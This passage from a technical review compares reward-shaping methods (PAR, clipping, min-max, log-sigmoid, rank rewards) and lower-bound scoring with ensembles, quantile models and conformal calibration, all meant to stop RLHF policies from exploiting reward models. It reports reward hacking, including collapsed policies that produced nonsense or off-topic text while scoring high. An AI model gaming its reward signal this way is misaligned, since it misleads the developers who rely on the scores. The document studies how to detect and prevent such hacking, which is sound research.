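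They compared the unshaped score with five transformations of it. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, these were:

- standardising, $(r-\mu)/s$;
- clipping to between $\mu - s$ and $\mu + s$;
- min-max scaling, $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, with the lowest and highest scores seen so far;
- the log-sigmoid transformation, $\log \sigma(r - r_{85})$, where $r_{85}$ is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the scores of reference responses;
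- their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR).

PAR compares the response with $M$ reference responses to the same prompt, ten by default:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to the reference response. The reward never exceeds 1. It is 0.5 when the two responses score the same, 0.88 when the new one scores 2 points higher, and 0.98 when it scores 4 points higher.

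Three further runs changed the reward model. One used the ODIN design, one penalised large scores during reward-model training, and one (WARM) averaged the weights of five reward models. Each policy trained for one pass through the data, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 then judged it on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

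| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
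| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |

Clipping did not help. The policies in these runs collapsed, and the clipped policy scored lower on MT-Bench than the unshaped one. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on unshaped scores produced a string of phrases about silicon, nebulae and celestial gardens. In a separate experiment, another such policy was asked to compare the prices of two holidays and gave a long description of Caribbean beaches with no prices.

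The table shows each policy's last checkpoint rather than its best, so a method that merely delayed exploitation beyond the end of the run would look as good as one that prevented it. The researchers say that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so stopping at exactly the right moment matters less. When they continued the three best methods for a second pass, min-max and WARM declined, while PAR held up.

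The setting was also harsh, with a small model, a weak KL penalty and a reward model that was wrong on three pairs in ten. ODIN, which did well in its own paper, produced the longest responses of any method tested here. Methods that failed in this setting may still work in others.

### Why one clip failed and another helped

In a separate set of runs with the same model and data, Fu and colleagues replaced the clip with a fixed ceiling, $\min(r, 5.0)$. This reduced exploitation, and lower ceilings raised the win rate. The clip had failed completely in this setting, and the most obvious difference between the two methods is that the clip's bounds moved.

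The pseudocode in the appendix confirms that the failed clip used running statistics. If the policy's average score rises from 0 to 8 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the cap rises from 1 to 9. A response that scores 8.5 is then not clipped, whereas the fixed ceiling would reduce its reward to 5.

The comparison is not proof, because the two clips differed in other ways. Only the running clip had a floor. It also flattened about a third of scores, if they were normally distributed, while the share above the 5.0 ceiling depends on the score distribution, which would have to be known to express that ceiling as a percentile. A run with the same one-standard-deviation clip, but with the mean and standard deviation fixed at the reference policy's values, would settle the question. It would also come close to testing percentile clipping, since those bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles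 of normally distributed scores.

Fixed bounds are not enough to prevent exploitation either. One curve the researchers tried was $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the response's score minus a reference response's score. It has the same bounds as PAR, 0 and 1, but it is nearly flat over the scores that responses get at the start of training and steepest at $x = 3$. The policy learned slowly at first and then exploited the reward model.

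Another measurement helps explain that failure. The researchers compared the probability that the reward model gave to the policy's responses with how often DeepSeek-V3 actually preferred them. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response, and then diverged. The shifted curve therefore offered its largest incentives where the reward model was least reliable, whereas PAR's slope is steepest at zero and has fallen by a third at 1.4 points. The measurement also suggests placing a hard cap for this reward model about 1.4 points above the reference score.

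Centring rewards by prompt also helped. A plain sigmoid of the raw score, $\sigma(r)$, did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference response, although both stay between 0 and 1. Without a reference score, the curve is flat for prompts whose ordinary responses all score high and steep for others. The running clip had the same problem because it applied one pair of bounds to all prompts. Ten reference responses per prompt gave nearly the same training curves as one, so the fix needs little extra compute.

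### A stronger KL penalty in disguise

The success of min-max scaling needs a different explanation. It flattens nothing: it is a straight line, so an overrated response keeps its whole lead. What it changes is the size of the reward in relation to the KL penalty. Dividing the score by $k$ gives

$$\frac{r}{k} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{k}\big(r - k\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

and since PPO standardises the advantages in these runs, the factor $1/k$ in front largely drops out. The policy then trains as if the KL coefficient had been $k$ times larger. If the scores had ranged over 20 points, min-max would have raised the effective coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that an explicit increase from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced exploitation. The range can only widen as training goes on, so the effective penalty gets stronger as the policy finds higher scores.

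PAR similarly gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward. Its slope is at most 1/4, so the penalty counts at least four times as much as it does with the raw score, and about 57 times as much for a response that scores 4 points above the reference. The running clip has a slope of 1 between its bounds, so it leaves the penalty at its original, very weak level there. The penalty's relative weight may also explain why Zheng and colleagues kept training stable with a moving clip, since they divided the scores by their standard deviation and used a KL coefficient ten times larger.

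This reading is an inference from the formulas, and it can't fully explain the results. The fixed ceiling helped without rescaling the scores below it, and the uncentred sigmoid did poorly although its slope is as small as PAR's. But it does mean that the effective strength of the KL penalty differs greatly between the methods in the table. A fair comparison would tune the KL coefficient for each method, or compare policies at the same distance from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold-score curves.

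### Training with and without a critic

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the unshaped score on a second dataset, which contains requests for help, using four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, three of the models exploited the unshaped score. For Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, the proxy score eventually collapsed, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented the exploitation in all three models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward.

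They also tried advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a critic but no ratio clip. With Gemma2-2B, the unshaped run ended at a win rate of 0.40 and the PAR run at about 0.74. GRPO, which has no critic, gave a different picture:

| Base model under GRPO | Unshaped score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable | Stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Mild late decline | Mild late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | Fell from 0.68 to 0.52 | Ended near 0.62 |
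| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ended near 0.84 | Ended near 0.81 |

PAR clearly helped only one of the four models, and there it reduced the decline without preventing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning, reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above both.

The researchers take the smaller effect under GRPO as support for their view that bounded rewards work mainly by keeping the critic stable. This is reasonable, but GRPO differs from PPO in two other ways that would also shrink PAR's benefit. First, it standardises rewards within each group and applies the KL penalty separately in the loss, so rescaling the rewards no longer strengthens the penalty. Second, standardisation already limits outliers, since no advantage can exceed 2 with the five responses per group used in these runs.

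An invented group of five responses shows the effect PAR can still have. The responses score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 8 points above the reference. With unshaped scores, the top response gets an advantage of 1.95 and the other four get negative advantages, from −0.83 to −0.14. With PAR, the top response gets 1.33, the responses at 3 and 3.5 become positive, and the lowest falls to −1.59. The update is more balanced, but it still favours the top response most.

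The PAR paper's theorem on the variance of returns adds little here. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, it bounds the variance at 1,000,000, because the proof allows for a reward of almost 1 at every token. Only the last token receives the PAR reward, which by itself can contribute a variance of at most 0.25. The measured critic loss, which was lower and steadier with PAR, is better evidence.

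Two authors also judged 200 pairs of responses from PAR checkpoints by hand. They preferred the policy's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to the 68.5% for GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). The check covered only PAR, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the competing runs.

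*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested clipping intervals with GRPO, and accuracy hardly depended on the interval. The reward is the log-odds $\log D - \log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a token belongs to a good piece of reasoning. Clipping to [0, 2] treats every probability below 0.5 as 0.5 and every one above 0.88 as 0.88, while clipping to [−10, 10] changes only probabilities below 0.00005 or above 0.99995. The results were probably similar because the reward model keeps learning, with the policy's own responses as negative examples whenever the final answer disagrees with the expert's. It therefore soon stops rewarding exploits that lead to wrong answers, whichever interval is used.

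### What happens to scores above the cap

A hard cap makes all scores above it equal. A smooth curve keeps them in order but squeezes them together, and a linear rescaling keeps both their order and their relative spacing. How much this matters depends on the KL coefficient, so the table compares these transformations for one prompt at $\beta = 0.05$. The reference scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and PAR uses one reference response that scores 0. The last two columns give the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response scoring 12, first against one scoring 4 and then against an ordinary good one scoring 1.

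| Transformation | Score 1 | Score 4 | Score 12 | 12 against 4 | 12 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 12 | $3 \times 10^{69}$ | $4 \times 10^{95}$ |
| Division by the 5th–95th percentile range | 0.30 | 1.22 | 3.65 | $10^{21}$ | $10^{29}$ |
| Cap at the 95th percentile | 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.71 | −0.05 | −0.00 | 2.7 | 1.5 million |
| PAR | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 217 |
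| Percentile rank | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 24 |

All the bounded transformations remove nearly all of the incentive to raise the score from 4 to 12. They differ much more in how strongly they favour an exploit over a merely good response, and the hard cap is among the weaker defences against this. Most of that difference comes from scale. Raising $\beta$ to 0.12 would reduce the cap's factor from 400,000 to 217, the same as PAR's.

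The log-sigmoid transformation, which Wang and others introduced in 2024 for combining several rewards, is the closest to a soft percentile cap. It is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 well below the 85th percentile, so it preserves the differences between bad responses. It bends around the 85th percentile, and far above that the reward approaches zero from below. This is useful when a response has to satisfy two reward models at once, say for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a very high score on one can't make up for a bad score on the other. But the transformation has no floor. A response 10 points below the reference percentile gets −10, and a single terrible response can still dominate the critic's loss. That may be one reason it did less well than PAR in the comparison, although its weaker effective KL penalty is another.

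### Ranks instead of scores

A percentile-rank reward discards the score and keeps only the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower. Two methods for training language models, InfAlign (2024) and QRPO (2025), build on such ranks. Their appeal is that the reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model's scale, so the constant $Z$ in the optimum has a known value:

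$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

The largest possible weight is $e^{1/\beta}$, so the optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{1}{\beta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$ this limit is 20, the same as with a cap at the 95th percentile. The cap's limit holds for any positive $\beta$, while the rank's limit rises as the KL penalty weakens, reaching 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. However, the rank still gives a response at the 99th percentile a higher reward than one at the 96th, while the cap gives both the same reward.

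In practice the rank comes from a finite sample. With eight reference responses to a prompt, the rank can take only nine values, and every response that beats all eight gets the maximum. The method therefore has a hard cap at the highest reference score and the same sampling problems as per-prompt caps.

Ranking the responses in a training batch against each other avoids this, since a batch always has a top response. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, converts each response's rank into a percentile and then into a normal score. With $N$ responses, the highest possible advantage is $\Phi^{-1}(1 - \tfrac{1}{2N})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile to a normal score, compared with $\sqrt{N-1}$ under ordinary standardisation.

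| Responses ranked together | Largest advantage, standardised | Largest advantage, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 3.10 |

For the earlier batch of ten scores, ranking gives the outlier an advantage of 1.64 and the best ordinary response 1.04, compared with 1.71 and 1.08 under the cap of 1.5. Ranking therefore gives almost the same protection without requiring a reference sample or chosen bounds, and the outlier's advantage would still be 1.64 if it scored 1,200.

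Ranking within the batch has two drawbacks. First, it exaggerates trivial differences. The responses that scored −0.1 and 0 end up 0.26 apart, more than two-fifths of the new gap between the top two responses, whose original scores differed by 11 points. Second, because responses are compared with the current policy's own output, an exploit stays at the top however common it becomes, until every response contains it. Like a moving cap, ranking steadies each update but does not limit drift over many updates.

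### Percentile scaling in games and robot control

The last of these alternatives uses percentiles only to set the scale. It comes from DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its environment. DreamerV3 tracks the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides the returns by that distance, unless it is below 1. A few extreme returns barely change this distance, just as they barely change the interquartile range, so they stay extreme after the division.

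In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added this scaling and several other DreamerV3 techniques to PPO, and tested them on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. They applied the scaling to the advantages. On its own, it slightly improved the Atari results when the game rewards were unclipped and slightly worsened them when each reward was clipped to between -1 and 1. With all the techniques, unclipped PPO recovered most of the performance lost by removing clipping, but still did slightly worse than plain PPO with clipping.

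Sullivan and colleagues found that percentile scaling worked best when combined with PPO's usual standardisation of advantages. The order matters, because dividing every advantage in a batch by one number has no effect if PPO standardises them afterwards. The Atari result also depends on the wide range of maximum scores, from 10 to 89 million, across games that share a single group of settings. RLHF lacks this range. A reward model's scores usually span ten or twenty points, which is more like the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. On those tasks, percentile scaling alone did no better than plain PPO.

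## How lower-bound scores are built and what they guarantee

Clipping, smooth curves and rank rewards cannot distinguish an excellent response from an exploit with the same score. Lower-bound scoring might be able to, because it also uses an estimate of each score's uncertainty.

That estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same kind of preference data with different random seeds or different subsets of the data. The models agree on responses like those in the training data, where the labels largely determine the scores, but they can differ more on unfamiliar responses. A response that exploits one model's quirk will therefore often get lower scores from the others. The models can also disagree about an excellent answer in an unusual style, so the method helps only if they disagree more about exploits.

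### Means, multipliers and minimums

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the ensemble's scores for a response and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The simplest lower-bound score is

$$r_{\mathrm{low}} = \mu - k\sigma,$$

where the multiplier $k$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose $k$ is 1.6. A good response with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 2.0 − 0.48 = 1.52. An exploit with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5 gets 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. The exploit led by 3 points and now trails by 0.52, a reversal that no cap can produce. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy now favours the good response by a factor of $e^{10.4}$, or about 33,000, relative to the odds under the reference policy. The multiplier has to be large enough, though. Below 1.36, the exploit stays ahead.

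Another rule takes the lowest score that any model in the ensemble gives. If the models' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding models to the ensemble therefore lowers the score on average, as raising $k$ does.

Both rules require the models' scores to share a zero point, which preference training doesn't ensure. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 3, and another scores them at 12 and 13. Both models score B 1 point higher than A, yet the standard deviation across models is 7.1 for each response, and the minimum always comes from the first model. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response to the same prompt fixes this.

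### Reward models that predict quantiles

A single network can also predict a low quantile of the ratings a response would receive. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained such a model on absolute ratings instead of preference pairs. For a quantile level $\tau$, quantile regression minimises the pinball loss

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \tau \max(0, u) + (1-\tau)\max(0, -u),$$

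where $u$ is the rating minus the prediction. At $\tau = 0.1$, a prediction 1 point too high costs 0.9 and a prediction 1 point too low costs 0.1. The average loss is lowest when nine times as many ratings lie above the prediction as below it, which is the 10th percentile.

Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, honesty and code style. It does this with linear layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. Another network reads the prompt, assigns a weight to each attribute and adds up the weighted quantiles. This sum gives the exact quantiles of the combined score only if the attributes rise and fall together. If two equally weighted attributes vary independently with the same normal spread, adding their quantiles makes the combined spread about 40% too wide.

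On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model without quantiles, scored 90.8. The quantile model's score used only the mean of its predicted distribution, so the comparison didn't test the low quantiles.

A low quantile of ratings measures something different from disagreement within an ensemble. Dorka models disagreement among raters, which more training data would not remove. An answer that half of readers love and half hate has a low 10th percentile even if the reward model predicts that split accurately. The predicted quantiles also need not spread out on a response unlike anything in the training data, so an exploit could get a high 10th percentile. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also use quantile regression, but treat a wide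 spread as a sign that the reward model is uncertain about the response. Their interpretation holds only if ratings vary more on the kinds of response that the model scores inaccurately.

### The exponential form

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a lower-bound score from the KL-penalised objective itself. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution $p$ over possible scores. An imagined adversary may then swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between the two. The resulting score is

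$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, with $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which moves probability towards low scores. The logarithm of $Q/p$ is then $-r/\beta - \log C$. Averaging it over $Q$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta \log C$. The two $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ terms cancel, which leaves

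$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

If $p$ is normal, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ equals $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so the score is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The sign of the correction depends on whether the derivation assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that averages over the uncertainty without assuming an adversary, and it yields $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which adds a bonus for uncertain responses. The mathematics therefore shows what pessimism implies once a developer has chosen it, but doesn't prove that pessimism is right.

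The exponential form includes other rules as special cases. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary is more constrained, and the lowest score in the ensemble as $\beta$ goes to zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations gives the same result only when $k = \sigma/(2\beta)$, so a fixed $k$ penalises very uncertain responses less than the variance penalty does.

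These differences matter at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. The table applies the two formulas to an ensemble in which four models score a response 4 and one scores it 0. The mean and sample variance are both 3.2.

| $\beta$ | Exponential form | Mean minus variance/(2$\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −28.80 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential form nearly equals the lowest score in the ensemble, while the normal formula gives a score nearly 29 points below it. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure at small $\beta$ but still recommend the normal formula as the default, because a small ensemble provides little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough. With $K$ models, its relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five models and falls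 to 10% only with 201. At $\beta = 0.05$, a true standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.5 points, which five models would estimate with an error of about 1.8. Hahami and colleagues allow a separate, larger coefficient for the uncertainty penalty, which seems necessary here.

In the exact solution of the objective, each model alone would give a response the weight $e^{r/\beta}$. Training on the mean score uses the geometric mean of these weights, while training on the exponential form uses their harmonic mean. One very small weight pulls the harmonic mean down almost regardless of the others.

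Dorka's reinforcement learning run scored each response by the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted quantiles instead of by a single low quantile. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, this score ranks responses exactly as the exponential form does. However, because it omits the logarithm, it leaves large gaps between the scores of bad responses and tiny gaps between those of good ones.

### Split-conformal calibration

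None of these formulas guarantees that true quality is actually above the score it produces. Split-conformal calibration sets the margin from measured errors instead. For a bound that should hold with probability $1-\alpha$, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ responses that played no part in training the reward model, and get a trusted rating for each on the same scale as the scores.
2. Compute each response's residual, its score minus its rating. A positive residual means that the reward model overrated the response.
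3. Sort the residuals from lowest to highest and take the one at rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, rounding up. This is the margin $q$.
4. Use $r - q$ as the lower bound for each new response.

With 99 calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest residual. The coverage statement is

$$P(\text{rating} \ge r - q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee requires the new response to be exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that every ordering of the 100 responses is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore no larger than the margin. Pan and colleagues use the same ranking argument to prove the coverage of their intervals. With fewer than nine calibration responses, a 90% bound requires a rank higher than $n$, so no finite margin exists.

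The argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the reward model is. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds even if the original predictions are badly calibrated, although better predictions give tighter bounds. With a very poor reward model, the lower bound can be valid but too low to be useful.

Preference pairs can't supply the ratings needed for calibration, because they show only which of two responses is better. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calibrated the scores of language-model judges against ratings by three people per text. A bound calibrated this way applies to the human rating, which includes the raters' inconsistency, so noisy raters widen the margin even when the reward model is accurate.

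### Why the margin must vary by response

Subtracting a constant margin $q$ from every score has no lasting effect on training unless some rewards are set separately from the scores. In GRPO, the group's mean also falls by $q$, so no advantage changes. The exact solution stays the same because it depends only on score differences. PPO's critic learns to predict returns that are $q$ lower, which cancels the shift. However, a fixed reward that the margin isn't subtracted from, such as −1 for a response cut off by the length limit, becomes a milder penalty relative to the other rewards.

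Dividing each residual by the response's uncertainty before sorting makes the margin scale with that uncertainty. The ratio at the chosen rank becomes the multiplier $k$, so the lower bound is $r - k\sigma$, where $k$ is measured instead of guessed. If the errors were normal and $\sigma$ were their true standard deviation, $k$ would be about 1.28 for a 90% bound and 1.64 for a 95% bound. A much larger value means that the ensemble is overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) uses a two-sided version of this method, with the width of the model's own interval as $\sigma$, because its targets ranged from proportions to values in the thousands. It treats groups with fewer than 15 calibration points as too small.

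If a quantile model's predicted 10th percentile is too high on average, subtracting a constant corrects the coverage but still leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by using quantiles to divide each response's predicted distribution into slices of equal probability, then calibrating how many neighbouring slices an interval needs. That number is the same for every response, but slice widths vary between responses, so interval widths do too.

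Choosing by lower bound suits a decision-maker who wants the highest utility they can guarantee with probability $1-\alpha$. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that if such a decision-maker knows only that their prediction sets have the stated coverage on average, the best strategy against the worst possible data is to pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. For responses, this means picking the one with the highest lower bound. A decision-maker who cares about average quality should choose differently. If the response scored at 5.0 with an uncertainty of 2.5 does average 5.0, choosing the safe 2.0 instead loses an average of 3 points each time.

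### What pessimism guarantees

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from a fixed dataset, call this approach pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates why it is needed with a choice among options, some with many recorded outcomes and some with few. An option with few outcomes can have the highest average by luck, and a rule that picks the highest average will then choose it even when plenty of data show that another option is good.

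A short proof shows what the lower bound changes. Suppose that the true quality $V(y)$ of every candidate lies within $w(y)$ of its score $r(y)$. Let $y^*$ be the best candidate and $\hat y$ the one with the highest lower bound, $r - w$. Then

$$V(\hat y) \ge r(\hat y) - w(\hat y) \ge r(y^*) - w(y^*) \ge V(y^*) - 2w(y^*).$$

The loss from choosing $\hat y$ is at most $2w(y^*)$, twice the uncertainty of the best candidate, however uncertain the others are. If $\hat y$ is instead the candidate with the highest reward-model score, which may be an exploit, the bound is $w(y^*) + w(\hat y)$. With the margins from the earlier example, 0.48 for the good response and 4.0 for the exploit, the two bounds are 0.96 and 4.48 if the good response is the best candidate.

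The full theorems extend this to policies. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the responses of one good policy for the learned policy to do nearly as well as that one, whereas without it they must cover the responses of every policy that training might choose. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves such a result for any valid estimate of uncertainty. For linear problems, it also proves that no method can do better by more than factors that depend on the number of features and decision steps.

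*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies the theory to learned rewards. It constructs a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons $n$ are used to fit the reward model. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, with high probability.

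Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove a similar result for best-of-n. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, such as the outputs of a frozen language model, and that only the weights need learning. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the estimated score becomes normally distributed around the true one, which gives the lower bound

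$$r(y) - z\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(y)^\top S\, \phi(y)}{n}}.$$

The matrix $S$ describes the uncertainty in the weights, and $z$ is a normal quantile such as 1.96. The expected loss from picking the candidate with the highest lower bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and also depends on how well the data cover the best responses. In simulations with three features, 95% intervals for the weights contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time.

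The proof requires the bound to hold for all responses at once, which is much harder than 95% coverage for a single response. If the errors are normal, covering every possible response in the simulations takes a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 1.96. With 4,096 features, as in Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the multiplier rises to about 65, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in most cases. Covering only 16 candidates from below takes a multiplier of about 2.7, so the theory is more practical for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, which searches a vast set of responses.

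Language models also fit the theorems' other assumptions poorly. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), earlier guarantees that needed coverage of only one policy relied on convexity or linearity conditions that language models don't meet. The data may also fail to cover the good policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points to an RLHF run in which responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely as at the start. If the good policy is that far from the data, a guarantee that depends on covering it is of little use. Applying a per-prompt percentile cap to the lower-bound scores would keep the optimal policy's probability ratios below 20, so the two defences could support each other.

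*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduces a pessimistic method that needs no separate uncertainty estimate. The paper proves that ordinary best-of-n achieves the best possible loss only under a strict coverage condition and with a well-chosen $n$, and that it gets worse when $n$ is too large. The alternative method uses rejection sampling to penalise the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which increases with the Rényi divergence of order 2. According to the paper's theory, this method doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

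### How optimisation breaks coverage

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains that conformal coverage is guaranteed only on average over new cases and possible calibration sets, not for a particular case or set. With 99 calibration responses, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. The average guarantee also need not hold for responses selected by optimisation.

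The averaging over responses is more dangerous. Suppose 5% of reference responses contain a fault that the reward model always overrates, so the bound fails on all of them. The bound can still cover 90% of responses overall if it holds on 94.7% of the rest. Coverage falls to 47% if training spreads the fault to half the policy's responses, and to zero if it spreads to all of them. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the stated coverage for nearly every kind of response, but only if the calibration set grows without limit, the model's quantiles approach the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak.

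Selecting the highest-scoring response breaks the coverage guarantee even when the reward model's errors are pure noise. If true quality and error are independent and both standard normal, a margin of 1.28 gives 90% coverage for a random response. Coverage falls to about 59% for the highest-scoring of 10 responses, 26% for the highest of 100, and 9% for the highest of 1,000. The selected response tends to have a large positive error, so it isn't exchangeable with the calibration responses.

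Reinforcement learning selects in the same way over thousands of updates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes the underlying difficulty to estimating the objective from data and then optimising it adaptively. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines the general case, in which a fitted model helps choose new inputs while the relation between inputs and true labels stays the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the analysis to repeated rounds of such choices, which is closer to training.

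### Restoring coverage

For best-of-n, developers can correct this by running the same selection on each calibration prompt and collecting ratings only for the selected responses, which are then exchangeable with future selected responses. In the example with 100 candidates, this raises the margin for 90% coverage from 1.28 to about 2.8. If the selection itself uses $r - k\sigma$, changing $k$ changes which responses are selected, so the final $k$ needs to be checked again.

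Reweighting can make old labels usable after the policy changes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that coverage still holds when the inputs change if each calibration residual is weighted by how much likelier its input has become. These ratios are available for language models, because both the policy and the reference policy assign a probability to every response, but they can be very large. The method also weights the new response's unknown error by that response's ratio, and treats the error as infinite. With 1,000 calibration responses whose weights average 1, a 90% bound therefore has an infinite margin for any response that has become more than 111 times likelier, which means the old labels can't support a useful bound for that response.

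In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) keep the ratios manageable by comparing short summaries of a judge model's verdicts instead of whole responses. In every training iteration, they sample fresh responses without labelling them, train a classifier to distinguish their summaries from the original ones, and derive the weights from its output. The method assumes that a given verdict implies the same distribution of true quality before and after training. Exploitation would violate this assumption, because a policy that has learned to fool the judge gets good verdicts for worse responses.

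Developers can avoid the assumption by sampling from the current policy at intervals, collecting new ratings and recomputing $k$. Ninety-nine ratings at each of ten checkpoints total 990, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train their proxies. Each new bound is valid for the policy that produced the samples and starts to go out of date with the next update. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) limit the loss of coverage under gradual drift by giving recent observations more weight. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the drift, using calibration data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it.

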